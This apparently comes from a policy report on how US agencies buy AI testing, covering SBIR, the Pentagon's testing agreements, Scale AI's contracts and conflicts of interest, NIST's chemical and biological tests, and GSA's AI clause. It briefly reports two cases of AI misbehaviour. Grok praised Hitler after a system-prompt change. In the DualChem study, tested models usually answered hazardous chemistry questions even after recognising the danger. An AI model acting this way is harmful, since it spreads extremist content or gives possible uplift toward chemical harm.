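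Open competitions targeted "dual-use" products, which have both private and military customers. Many applicants were already developing something for the private market and needed only to show that the military could use it too. Among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry, Open's advantage in winning defence contracts was 16.4 points, compared with 9.4 points for the full set of proposals. A firm whose only possible customer is the government might gain much less.

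### Earlier evidence on SBIR

Older studies disagree about whether SBIR helps firms. *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (Lerner 1999) compared winners with similar firms over a decade and found that the winners grew significantly faster. The benefit appeared only in regions with a lot of venture capital, and firms with several awards did no better than firms with one. Scott Wallsten (2000) found that larger firms won more awards, but that the awards did not lead them to hire more people, and that firms cut their own research spending by about a dollar for every dollar they received.

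Lerner's method could not fully separate the effect of an award from the government's skill in picking good firms. Wallsten tried to correct for this, which may partly explain why their findings differ. Howell's 2017 study of Energy Department awards compared applicants just above and below the award cutoff and found that a Phase I award had large positive effects on venture capital and patents.

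The Energy Department's specified topics thus succeeded where the Air Force's failed. Howell and colleagues suggest two reasons: Energy topics are much broader, so that a single one may cover solar hardware and software in general, and the department attracts more newcomers. In 2019 about half of its awards went to firms that had not won in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department. A third possibility is that the Energy Department gives grants and pays in advance, whereas the military pays only after a firm reaches an agreed milestone, and a young firm may have trouble financing the work until then.

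Neither study found any benefit from winning a Phase II award, although the Air Force data covered only Conventional awards. This is surprising, since Phase II pays for the prototype. Investors may already expect a Phase II award when a firm wins Phase I, in which case the benefit of Phase II would show up in the Phase I results. Successful firms may also turn to private money instead of applying for Phase II.

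### Firms that live on awards

Critics call firms that win many SBIR awards but sell very little "SBIR mills". GAO's *Federal Research* (1999) already described concern in Congress about "frequent winners". The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Strengthening the Economic Promise of SBIR and STTR* cites an analysis in which 58.5% of Phase I awards from 2009 to 2019 went to companies that won at least two. But two awards in a decade hardly make a firm a mill, and GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2024) identified only 22 businesses with 50 or more Phase II awards between 2011 and 2020.

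The government has tried to address the problem with minimum standards. According to HSToday, a firm with more than 20 Phase I awards in five years had to win at least one Phase II award for every four Phase I awards. A firm with more than 15 Phase II awards in ten years had to show a certain amount of sales, investment or patents. The government's data were so poor that it had applied the second standard only once, in 2014. Congress raised the standards for the most frequent winners in 2022, but GAO found that most businesses already met the new ones.

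*The Big Lie* (2025), a paper from SBTC, a trade association for small technology companies, uses GAO's figures to argue that repeat winners produce more defence sales and investment than other firms. It reports 89 cents in later sales and investment for every Phase II dollar, and says the true figure is higher because agencies fail to record many Phase III contracts. *Strategic Options for the DOD SBIR Program* (Gaster, 2025), which SBTC also published, argues that excluding these firms would contradict many earlier evaluations.

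The 89 cents is weak evidence of success because it combines sales with investors' money and doesn't show what the firms would have sold without the awards. However, the Air Force study does not refute the defenders, because its main sample leaves out firms that had won before. It shows that a Conventional award makes a new firm more likely to win more awards, but it cannot show whether a firm with 50 awards does useful research for the military.

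The answer also depends on what SBIR is for. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) reviewed four decades of evaluations and found that SBIR firms follow very different strategies from venture-backed firms. The researchers see the programme as a way to pay for small, well-defined but risky technologies that benefit many people besides the buyer. By that standard, a firm could do valuable work for years without attracting an investor. A specialist that writes good safety tests for one agency might be such a firm, though funding it would not give the country an evaluation industry.

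### The lapse of 2025 and the new law

The legal authority for SBIR expired on September 30, 2025, while Congress argued over reforms, including what to do about repeat winners. Agencies stopped making new awards, according to *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. President Trump signed a renewal on April 13, 2026, which runs until September 30, 2031. By June, the Air Force Research Laboratory was awarding research contracts again, according to Host's *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts* (2026).

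From the 2027 financial year, each agency must limit how many proposals one firm may submit. This should hinder firms that apply for everything, but a firm that writes good proposals can still win year after year.

The law is also meant to help firms get from a prototype to a sale. The largest SBIR agencies may now give up to $30 million to a firm that already has a Phase II award, if the firm matches the money with new private investment or federal funds from outside SBIR. At the Defense Department, a senior purchasing official must also commit to including the product in the department's budget plans, which makes the implied promise of a later sale firmer. However, few evaluation firms are likely to raise millions of dollars in matching money.

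The lapse shows the risk to any firm that relies on one programme. A test that stays useful for two years loses a quarter of that time in a six-month stop.

### Open competitions for evaluation tools

One reason to use Open competitions to buy AI tests is that most agencies do not know which failures to look for. An agency that writes a detailed specification too early will get a checklist tool, whereas an Open competition lets a firm point out a danger that the agency has overlooked. The first award is small enough for the agency to fund many ideas and drop most of them.

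But an agency also needs to compare systems. Suppose it is choosing between three AI models for answering questions about benefits, and three firms have each proposed a different test. One measures factual accuracy, another how often the model wrongly tells people they are ineligible, and the third how well it handles other languages. All three tests may be good, but if each firm tests one model, the agency can't tell which model is best. It must choose a test, or a fixed set of them, and run it the same way on every model. A specification is useful for this kind of comparison, which the Air Force didn't need to make when it looked for new products.

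A sensible compromise would be to specify the problem first and the test later. The agency could ask for ways to find claimants whom an AI system wrongly refuses, and let firms use invented cases, past decisions or interviews with claimants. After trying the prototypes, it would choose one method, fix the questions and scoring rules, and apply it to every supplier. Patent and investment results from the Energy Department's broad topics and the looser Air Force topics suggest this much freedom can be enough, but they do not measure the quality of tests.

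The agency would need competent staff for this, because an Open winner in the Air Force had to find a unit that understood its product and might buy it. A firm with a new AI test would struggle to find such a unit in a department that has as few evaluation specialists as the Treasury. Phase II awards range from $300,000 to $2 million. The largest could cover the 1.5 million euros assumed earlier for building a test and perhaps a year of updates, but after that the firm would need customers to fund the test's upkeep.

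The private customers are the hardest part of the programme to reproduce for AI evaluation. Open awards worked best for firms that could also sell to private buyers, but private buyers have little reason to pay for AI tests that protect claimants from being wrongly refused. An Open competition would therefore probably attract many tests of coding or office work and fewer of the tests that most need public money. The agency could correct for this by reserving some awards for tests of harms that private buyers ignore, and by promising to buy the best of those tests.

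Private customers could also compromise a firm's independence. Howell and colleagues name Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, among the firms that entered defence work through an Open award and are becoming significant contractors. The most likely private buyers of AI tests are the companies that develop AI models. A government that follows the Air Force's example and favours firms with commercial prospects may hire evaluators that depend on the companies they test.

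## The Pentagon's agreements for testing AI

In January 2022 the US Defense Department tried to create a supply of AI tests more directly than by paying small firms for research. It signed agreements with 79 companies that let federal agencies spend up to $249.5 million on testing the agencies' AI systems. More than three years later, a database of federal contracts listed no orders under these agreements. One of the 79 companies, Scale AI, did much better under a different kind of agreement, which lets the military spend up to $500 million on its data services, AI applications and testing software.

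### What the Pentagon offered to buy

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which later became part of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), asked for offers in February 2021. Its head of testing, Jane Pinelis, wanted to help new technology cross the "valley of death", the period when a firm has a working product but no military customer. In Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence*, Pinelis said connecting suppliers to the military required funding and a contract through which units could buy. The agreements provided only the contract, so each unit had to pay for tests from its own budget.

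The Pentagon expected to sign 15 to 25 agreements, according to Edwards (2021). It signed 79, and JAIC counted 44 small businesses and 35 large ones among the winners. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, a commercial database's record of Scale AI's agreement, lists the company as a small business, although Scale AI put its own value at $7.3 billion when it announced the deal.

Few of the 79 specialise in testing. The list in Sweetspot's *CDAO AI Test and Evaluation (T&E) Blanket Purchase Agreement* includes Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, IBM and Accenture, along with AI companies such as DataRobot. Many of the firms the Pentagon invited to test AI also sell AI systems, or weapons that contain them.

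CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services*, a leaflet for buyers, divides the offerings into tools and services. Suppose the Army has a program that finds vehicles in drone photographs. The tools would include labelled photographs, a "test harness" that feeds them to the program and records its answers, and software for analysing its mistakes. A testing service might check the program alone, then check it with the drone's own camera and computer, and finally check whether soldiers can use it in realistic conditions. That last step, called operational testing, can reveal problems that tests on photographs would not show, such as soldiers who stop checking the program's answers.

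This list named types of testing and let each unit decide what to measure, which was sensible for a buyer that did not yet know how its AI systems would fail.

### From request to order

The Pentagon used blanket purchase agreements, which set general terms with a supplier in advance but do not oblige the government to buy anything. Each purchase needs a separate "call order". CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) sets out the steps.

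The Army unit in the example would describe the result it wants, research the market, estimate the price and set aside the money. It would send the paperwork to CDAO for review. A contracting officer would then send the request to all 79 firms, which usually have about ten days to reply. A firm that does not bid must briefly give a reason, such as a conflict of interest. The officer would compare the offers on price and any other criteria in the request, such as technical approach or past work, and pick one.

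The officer could skip this competition if the need was urgent, if only one firm could do the work, or if the order followed logically from an earlier one that all 79 firms had a chance to win. CDAO promised in its leaflet an order in less than 90 days from start to finish.

A single order normally could not exceed $15 million. A losing firm could complain to an ombudsman, but under the guide it could protest a Defense Department order to GAO only if the order exceeded $25 million, which was above the normal limit.

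In principle, this arrangement protected the government well against supplier lock-in, because every order could go to a different firm. It also meant that a firm could hold an agreement for five years without earning anything from it.

### A ceiling without orders

The $249.5 million was a ceiling on what agencies could spend through the agreements over five years, but it was easy to mistake for a company's income. GovConWire's *Scale AI Awarded $249M DOD BPA to Serve as Governmentwide AI Partner* reported it as an award to Scale, while DataRobot (2022) announced its own selection under a ceiling of the same size. If every holder had been awarded that much, the Pentagon would have promised almost $20 billion.

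The firms shared a single spending ceiling. If agencies had spent all of it and divided the work evenly, each firm would have received about $3.2 million over five years, roughly enough to build the hypothetical test described earlier and keep it current for three years.

Agencies appear to have spent nothing under the agreements. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)*, which covers all the agreements, showed $0 committed in about April 2025, when 65% of the ordering period had passed. The record for Scale also shows $0, as does HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0016*, the record for BCMC, a small consulting firm.

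The database lists the ceiling for all the agreements as $15 million, which is apparently the limit on a single order. But it can record orders under this kind of agreement. JAIC set up a similar group of agreements for preparing the data that AI systems learn from, and HigherGov's *W52P1J22G0174* shows $12.7 million committed to one holder, Bytecubed. The database may have missed secret orders, and agencies may have placed orders since 2025. CDAO should know the true figure, because it instructs outside agencies in its guide to report each order within five business days. On the available evidence, the agreements brought the firms little or no revenue in their first three years.

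The military did want some AI testing. Defense Daily lists a $44.9 million Army contract with MORSECORP, one of the 79 firms, for advanced testing of AI and machine-learning programs. The Army committed $3.2 million at the start, from its 2022 research and testing budget. This contract was separate from the agreements and worth three times their normal limit on an order, so they were poorly suited to one of the larger purchases that might have gone through them.

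A more important reason is probably that no rule required units to use the agreements, whereas the 2002 policy on security products made testing necessary. A unit with a fixed budget could pay an outside firm to look for faults in a system or use the same money to buy more of the system, and buying more was less likely to embarrass anyone.

The list of suppliers also became outdated. Firms had to apply by March 2021, well before ChatGPT made language models a common purchase. *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (HigherGov, 2021) summarises the solicitation, which allowed the government to add new firms and drop poor ones. But *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*, published on Tradewinds, the purchasing site that CDAO uses, states that the government reviewed its likely needs and decided not to admit any firms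 in the 2025 financial year. An evaluator founded after the deadline could compete for these orders only as another firm's subcontractor.

CDAO directed newcomers to an online marketplace where firms post video pitches. Scale AI's *Contracts* explains that the government treats an accepted pitch as having already won a competition, so a unit can buy the product almost as if there were only one possible supplier. This route is quicker for a young firm, but the firm still has to find a unit with money. The 79 agreements expire in January 2027 unless CDAO renews them.

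### Scale AI's tests for language models

Scale began in 2016 by labelling data for self-driving cars. Its workers marked pedestrians and vehicles in images so that AI systems could learn to recognise them. It later supplied training data for language models. Scale also had military customers early on. Jamison (2025) reports that it had a $90.8 million Army research contract from 2020, partly for labelled datasets.

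In 2024 CDAO gave Scale a one-year contract to develop a way to test large language models. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* explains why this is harder than testing a program that sorts pictures. A picture either contains a cat or it doesn't, so the tester can count the errors. A language model can answer the same question correctly in many ways, and a small change in wording may alter the meaning.

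Scale's solution was to build held-out tests with help from people in the department. They would write questions and matching answers, and several rounds of reviewers would check that each answer met the standard expected of a human in the military. One planned use was organising the findings in after-action reports, which units write after an exercise or operation. Scale would then run existing models on the questions and summarise the results in a model card, a short document on what a model is suited to and how well it performs.

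Officials wanted to automate as much of the testing as possible to get a basic picture of each new model quickly. They hoped that a model in use would eventually alert them if it began to go beyond the subjects it had been tested on.

The method's strengths are that people who know the work decide what a good answer looks like and that developers never see the questions. But a good score on after-action reports would not show whether an officer would notice if the model left out an important failure. Scale also planned to collect feedback from users, which might catch some of these problems, but users can only report the mistakes they notice.

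The contract could also lead to supplier lock-in. Scale AI said it would build the tests for the department and integrate them into its own testing platform. The Pentagon can replace Scale easily only if it owns the questions, answers and past results, and another firm's software can read them.

### Other transactions

Scale's largest agreement with CDAO is an "other transaction", a type of contract exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Congress allowed these agreements partly to attract technology companies that found those rules too slow and burdensome. They often begin with a prototype. If the prototype succeeds and the Pentagon chose the supplier competitively, the Pentagon can sign a production agreement with that supplier without another competition.

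Harris (2025), who runs Scale's defence business, wrote in *From Prototype to Production* that the company had worked with CDAO on a series of prototype agreements for two and a half years. In September 2025, Scale and CDAO signed a five-year production agreement with a ceiling of $100 million. CDAO raised the ceiling to $500 million in May 2026. Dan Tadross, the head of Scale's public-sector business, said in Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first deal.

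*Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) reports that any part of the department can start a project with any Scale product by sending money to a central contracting office, with no new call for offers. CDAO also pays part of the cost. By contrast, a unit that wanted a test from one of the 79 firms had to invite offers from all of them and pay the full cost.

The prospect of a large follow-on order encourages a firm to invest in its prototype, as in the US small-business programme. But firms compete when the sums are small and nobody knows which product will work best. A rival that develops a better test in 2027 cannot bid for a project under Scale's agreement and would need its own contract.

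Harris says the agreed prices are substantially better than a unit could negotiate alone. That is plausible for a bulk purchase, but it compares Scale's prices only with Scale's other prices. Competing bids would be a better check. Jamison reports that the Army received 11 bids before awarding Scale a separate $99.5 million research contract in August 2025.

The $500 million is again a ceiling, and testing may account for little of what the military spends. Harris describes projects in computer vision, decision support and data operations. Testing appears in the announcement mainly as one function of Scale's GenAI Platform, which government staff can use to adapt, test and run language models on secret networks. Bloomberg describes the deal as help with sifting data and making decisions. The agreement is good evidence that the Pentagon will pay for data and applications, but it gives little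 reason to think a firm could support itself by selling only testing.

### One company in several roles

Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, told a Senate forum in December 2023 that the company's work supported every leading language model, including those of OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Wang (2023) said this work included improving models with additional training data, testing them, and "red-teaming" them, or attacking them to find their weaknesses. Scale is therefore likely to be testing its own customers' products when it tests language models for the Pentagon.

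This creates a financial conflict, because a developer whose model gets a bad score can take its business elsewhere. It also threatens the secrecy of the tests. Someone who has written questions about after-action reports for the Pentagon might later write similar exercises for a developer's training data, without copying or meaning harm. The developer's model would then score higher on the Pentagon's test than its general ability warranted. Scale could reduce this risk by keeping the two groups of staff and their data separate, but an outsider would need to inspect its records to confirm that it had.

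Scale also sells Donovan, an application that uses generative AI to help intelligence analysts work through large amounts of text. If Scale tested Donovan, it would be evaluating its own product. Even a Scale test of the underlying language models could favour the ones that work well with Donovan. Ordinary federal purchasing rules have long restricted firms from evaluating their own products, or a competitor's, without safeguards. Those rules do not automatically apply to other transactions, so CDAO has to write equivalent protections into the agreement.

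Meta's investment made the conflict worse. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reports that Meta took 49% of Scale in a $14 billion deal in June 2025 and hired Wang as its chief AI officer. When Scale tests Meta's language models against others, it is now comparing its largest investor's products with those of that investor's rivals. Those rivals have good reason to hesitate before giving Scale early access to unreleased models, even though Meta holds a minority stake and Scale may well score every model the same way. Without that access, the Pentagon's tests would be less useful.

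Some of Scale's big partners were reportedly pulling back within weeks of the deal. In December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs in the team that refines models for AI developers and reorganised around business and government customers, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). Scale says it is still investing in refining models. If the shift continues, Scale will have more reason to please the Pentagon and less to please the other developers.

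Scale was not financially dependent on military testing in 2025. Jason Droege, its interim chief executive, told Axios that the applications business brought in $200 million to $300 million and described the data business as "very, very large". Scale could therefore afford to lose a testing contract, which protected its independence from the Pentagon but also meant testing was a side business.

There is no public evidence that Scale has ever changed a result to suit a customer or Meta. But the Pentagon would struggle to find out if it had, because secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

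Scale has also tried to influence policy, recommending in a paper on government use of AI that the federal government require testing, in proportion to the risk, before any agency runs a language model on its network. Such a rule would fill the gap that probably left the 79 agreements unused, and people with no financial stake support similar ideas. It would also bring Scale customers. Lobbying for the rule does not amount to vendor capture, but if officials let Scale decide which tests count, other evaluators' methods might not qualify.

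### The case for speed and integration

Scale and the Pentagon both argue that the military needs to buy AI much faster. Harris writes that ordinary purchasing is fragmented and takes years. The testing agreements support this complaint. JAIC took almost a year to award them after asking for offers, which is a long time given how quickly tests go out of date.

When CDAO awarded contracts to leading AI developers in July 2025, its head, Doug Matty, made a similar argument. According to CDAO, he said that combining commercial products in an "integrated capabilities approach" would speed up the military's use of advanced AI.

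Secrecy strengthens the argument for a single supplier. Scale's products can run on networks classified up to Top Secret. A new evaluator would need staff with security clearances and approved computers before it could see realistic data, and each additional contractor with access is another possible source of leaks. Labelling and testing also overlap, since the people who mark vehicles in training photographs can mark them in a test set too, and the military has to explain only once what it considers a vehicle.

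These are good arguments for quick contracts and shared computers, but weaker ones for letting one firm write the tests, supply the training data and sell the applications. CDAO could run everything on Scale's platform but have a different firm or a government laboratory write the questions, keep the answers and decide how to score them, though this would cost more and take somewhat longer. CDAO could also sign an other transaction agreement with a firm that only does evaluation, since these agreements are just as quick when the supplier has no other products to sell.

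### Software the government can keep

CDAO has also paid for its own testing software through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme. Intelligence Community News reports that CDAO's testing directorate issued a software challenge for the programme in November 2022, ten months after the 79 agreements began. Private firms and research laboratories write the tools, mostly for AI that recognises objects in images. One tool adds effects such as blur to photographs to find when a model starts to fail. Another looks for errors and duplicates in the test data. The tools follow common technical conventions, so a user can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Several are open source.

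As with the PREFORMA file checkers, open code lets the buyer pay someone else to maintain a tool. But a unit with a free tool has less need to order one, which may be another reason the 79 firms received no orders. Tools for images also cannot test how a language model answers questions, so the Pentagon still needs people to write good questions and mark the answers.

The military has long dealt with the consequences of not securing the rights to what it pays for. GAO reported in 2023 that the Pentagon relied heavily on contractors to maintain its F-35 fighters, partly because it lacked technical data it needed to do more of the work itself. An AI test is far simpler than a fighter, and a competent team could rewrite one in months. But the team could not recreate test scores for older models that the department no longer has.

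JAIC seems to have understood this risk. It gave buyers a guide to intellectual property for drafting their requirements, and CDAO offered them expert help with the rights to each order. A buyer of AI tests would benefit most from rights to the questions, the reference answers, the scoring rules and the full record of past results. A unit has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the supplier could still lose the work to a competitor. Under an agreement that needs no new competition, the unit has lost most of that power, unless CDAO negotiated the rights for everyone at the start.

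### Fewer testers at the Pentagon

A buyer also needs staff who can tell a good test from a bad one. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which dates from the 1980s, oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports to Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half its staff, saying some of its work was redundant.

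Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, said that the cut "speaks for itself". Khlaaf was commenting on CDAO's contracts with four developers of advanced AI models, and argued that proper testing usually takes much longer than those contracts seemed to allow. Khlaaf accepted that some experiments and research projects may not need such testing. But CDAO had said it wanted these models for critical national security problems, and for such uses the military has traditionally required an independent assessment of the supplier's claims.

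Khlaaf's example was Grok, a model from xAI, one of the four companies. Shortly before the contracts, Grok praised Hitler after xAI changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. A test run the week before would not have predicted this. Someone at the Pentagon has to know when a supplier has changed a model and insist on testing it again.

After the cuts, the department still has testers in the armed services' own test organisations and in CDAO's testing directorate. The office also dealt mainly with large weapons programmes rather than software bought by a single unit. Even so, its staff were among the few people in the department who were employed to question suppliers' claims and did not answer to the officials buying the system. They will be hard to replace quickly, as NIAP's validators were, and AI testing has fewer settled methods to teach new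 staff.

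## US civilian agencies: research agreements, contract clauses and in-house tests

Civilian agencies have much less money for AI testing than the Pentagon, but they have tried more ways of obtaining tests. NIST pays a few firms to write tests and accepts others from companies that work unpaid. GSA puts testing terms into its AI contracts, and both agencies also run their own tests.

### The centre at NIST

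The main civilian buyer is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, then added "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI, in 2026. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

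CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A developer can therefore refuse to hand over an unreleased model, which gives the centre some reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may want a competent tester, or it may prefer voluntary testing to compulsory rules.

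The centre's own staff do part of the work. NIST has advertised for someone to design and run evaluations of biological AI models. It used a fast hiring procedure meant for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates, and evaluation firms have to recruit from the same small group.

### Paid work on chemical, biological and hacking tests

In April 2025 NIST asked for offers to develop tests of AI models' potentially harmful knowledge of chemistry and biology. It warned bidders that the purchase still needed approval under the administration's cost-cutting programme, and that it would not cover their expenses if it had to cancel. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) announced five winners in August: the research organisation Battelle, the consultancy Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, Signature Science and SecureBio, a biosecurity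 non-profit that also does European work.

The five firms hold basic ordering agreements, which set terms for future orders but do not oblige the government to place any, like the Pentagon's 79 agreements. The ceiling is $3 million over up to five years, which Signature Science (2025) describes as the total for all the orders. If the five firms split that evenly over five years, each would receive $120,000 a year, roughly enough to employ one scientist.

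Unlike the Pentagon's agreements, these agreements soon led to paid work. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a commercial database's record of SecureBio's agreement, shows an order for $331,800 dated October 17, 2025, two months after the award. The most likely reason is that the office that made the agreements also had a budget and needed the tests itself, whereas the Pentagon left it to individual units to find the money and the need for tests. But the order would cover less than a quarter of the 1.5 million euros assumed earlier for building a test.

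NIST bought its hacking tests separately. HigherGov records a September 2025 order to the contractor Analygence for tasks that measure the cybersecurity skills of advanced models. The order is worth up to $2.1 million, of which NIST had committed about $814,000. That commitment and SecureBio's order total $1.15 million, about 11% of one year's budget for the centre.

Only two firms bid for the hacking work. Twenty bid for a $7.3 million NIST order to support the writing of AI standards, according to OrangeSlices' *GBS beats out 19 to win NIST Artificial Intelligence Standards Development*. The difference suggests that a government contractor can expect more money from writing about AI standards than from testing AI. It does not measure the size of the evaluation industry, because both competitions were open only to firms that already held certain government contracts.

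These purchases have mostly gone to existing organisations that already had other customers. Signature Science, for example, began selling AI safety services in 2023. NIST can at least change supplier easily, because it can send its next chemistry or biology order to any of the five.

### DualChem

NIST also obtained a chemistry test without paying for it. In February 2025 the centre and Scale AI announced a cooperative research and development agreement, which allows a federal laboratory to share staff, equipment and knowledge with a company but not to give it money. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, DualChem, which Scale published on October 28, 2026.

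DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making substances. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. Earlier chemistry tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize. Scale tested about 30 leading models on DualChem. They averaged about 50% correct, and the best reached roughly 67%.

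These scores alone are weak evidence of safety, since a model that answers more questions correctly is more useful to both an honest chemist and a poisoner. Scale's findings about the models' judgement are more informative. The models often assessed the danger of a question differently from experts, and they usually answered even when they had identified the danger. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A developer could use that result to improve its safeguards.

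Scale also wanted to learn how much "uplift" a model gives a novice, or how much more a novice can do with the model than without it. A question set like DualChem cannot measure this directly. Signature Science offers a closer test, a controlled laboratory study of whether a novice with a model can do expert work. Such studies are slow and need a laboratory, so question sets are most useful for deciding which models to test in the laboratory.

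### What an unpaid supplier gains

Scale gets no fee for DualChem, but it gets to work with government specialists on national-security risks and can show future customers that it built the centre's chemistry test. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry and that Scale hopes the project will be a "blueprint". He said Scale could repeat the work "over and over again across any domains that they care about" to give the government a testing capacity that covers every agency.

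Giving away the test is a reasonable investment for Scale, whose defence contracts and other business can pay for it. A small firm that only does evaluation could hardly give away 600 expert-written questions. Unpaid agreements therefore favour companies with other income, which in this field often comes from AI developers. Unpaid agreements may also take work from paid suppliers. NIST had already hired five organisations to develop chemical and biological tests when Scale was building one for free.

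Joint research saves the government money but gives it less control than a contract would. In a contract, NIST can set a delivery date and specify who will own the questions. In joint research, each side decides how much effort to contribute. DualChem was published twenty months after the agreement was announced, and a test of advanced models may stay useful for only two years.

Other partners contribute methods instead of questions. Collins (2026), in *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*, describes CAISI's work with the non-profit OpenMined. Such methods could let an evaluator run secret questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. That would help small evaluators, because a developer could grant them access at less risk.

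### Agencies that struggle to test what they buy

The centre tests for national-security risks. An agency that buys a chatbot or a system for assessing claims also needs to know whether the product works. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) looked at five agencies, including the Pentagon, and studied 13 purchases in depth. Officials at all five had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after signing a contract. NIST officials told GAO that there are not yet well-defined tests suitable for every AI service, because the services vary so much.

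The shortage of experts makes this worse. The Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to write good criteria for choosing the supplier of a system to help process benefit claims, because it had too few technical staff. Contracts can also prevent testing. Officials at FEMA, the disaster agency, needed a planning tool quickly, so they ordered it through an existing contract. That contract limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the supplier to test improvements to the tool after the award.

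Testing is useful when an agency manages to do it. In January 2023, Veterans Affairs retired SoKAT, a system meant to support suicide prevention, after deciding that it did not improve enough on existing systems to justify its cost. But officials did not record what they had learned, although the department was buying other AI for the same purpose. GAO recommended that four of the agencies collect such lessons, and all four agreed.

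In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, advised agencies to test a product before awarding a contract, using data that resembles their real work and that the supplier cannot see. Few agencies have the staff to write such tests, so this sound advice could have created plenty of work for evaluation firms. But OMB did not tell agencies to hire outside evaluators, and it gave them no money to do so.

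### The GSA and NIST partnership

GSA responded by building USAi, a shared platform that gives federal staff access to several companies' language models. GSA runs each leading model through the same performance tests over time. Officials told GAO that this helps them judge whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. This should appeal to budget offices, because an agency that finds the old version good enough saves money every month.

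The partnership GSA and the centre announced in March 2026 supports this platform. GSA said the centre would supply software and advice on method, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and help it test models during real federal work. The two agencies also promised guidelines and checklists for other agencies to use in their own purchases.

The most promising part of the plan is its tests in real work, which resemble the military's operational testing. The checklists could help an office without specialists if it treats them as a starting point. But the desktop settings of 2007 showed how easily agencies can end up reporting their score on a list and neglecting the risks outside it.

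Free shared tests may take some customers away from evaluation firms, but an agency that sees a model do badly on such a test may hire a specialist to find out why.

### What the GSA clause requires of sellers

GSA has also used its contracts to make sellers responsible for their models. It published a draft AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March and a revised draft in June. The final version took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that applies until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rule-making (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

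The clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or an office tool built on a language model, and the product handles government data. Most of it concerns the protection of that data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, and Will's reports together give the evidence and notices that a seller must provide:

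| When | What the seller must provide |
|---|---|
| To show compliance | Subcontracts that contain the required terms, signed statements from subcontractors, and records of the checks the seller made on them |
| On request | Documents and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles" |
| Within 72 hours | Notice of a serious breach of the clause |
| Within seven days | Notice of a change that makes the model materially more biased, less safe, less truthful or worse at its work |

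None of these duties requires an outside evaluator. A cloud company that wants FedRAMP approval must hire an accredited assessor, but an AI company can satisfy this clause with its own tests and paperwork, so the clause will probably bring more business to lawyers than to evaluation firms.

The seven-day notice could still encourage some testing, because a company can report that an update made its model less truthful only if it has measured truthfulness before and after the update. However, the clause sets no minimum standard for testing, and a company that does not test will find nothing to report.

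The government may also run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and it can suspend a model at any time. If it ends an order because the seller broke the terms, it can charge the seller for removing the model, up to 25% of the order's value ($500,000 on a $2 million order).

The June draft allowed the government to run these tests without warning and keep its benchmarks secret unless it penalised a seller for bias, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Secrecy keeps such tests out of training data, but it also hides faulty questions like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

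An agency without testers can make little use of the right to test. GSA can use the USAi tests. Other agencies could hire evaluation firms, which would make the clause a source of demand, but the clause does not require them to.

### "Unbiased AI" and its critics

The rules on bias come from a July 2025 executive order, which requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The June draft applied these principles throughout. Companies objected that nobody could promise to meet them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, wrote that contractors who do not control a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, also reports that Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, asked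 GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that the draft would exclude publishers of free models, who have no contract with the government and may never see its data.

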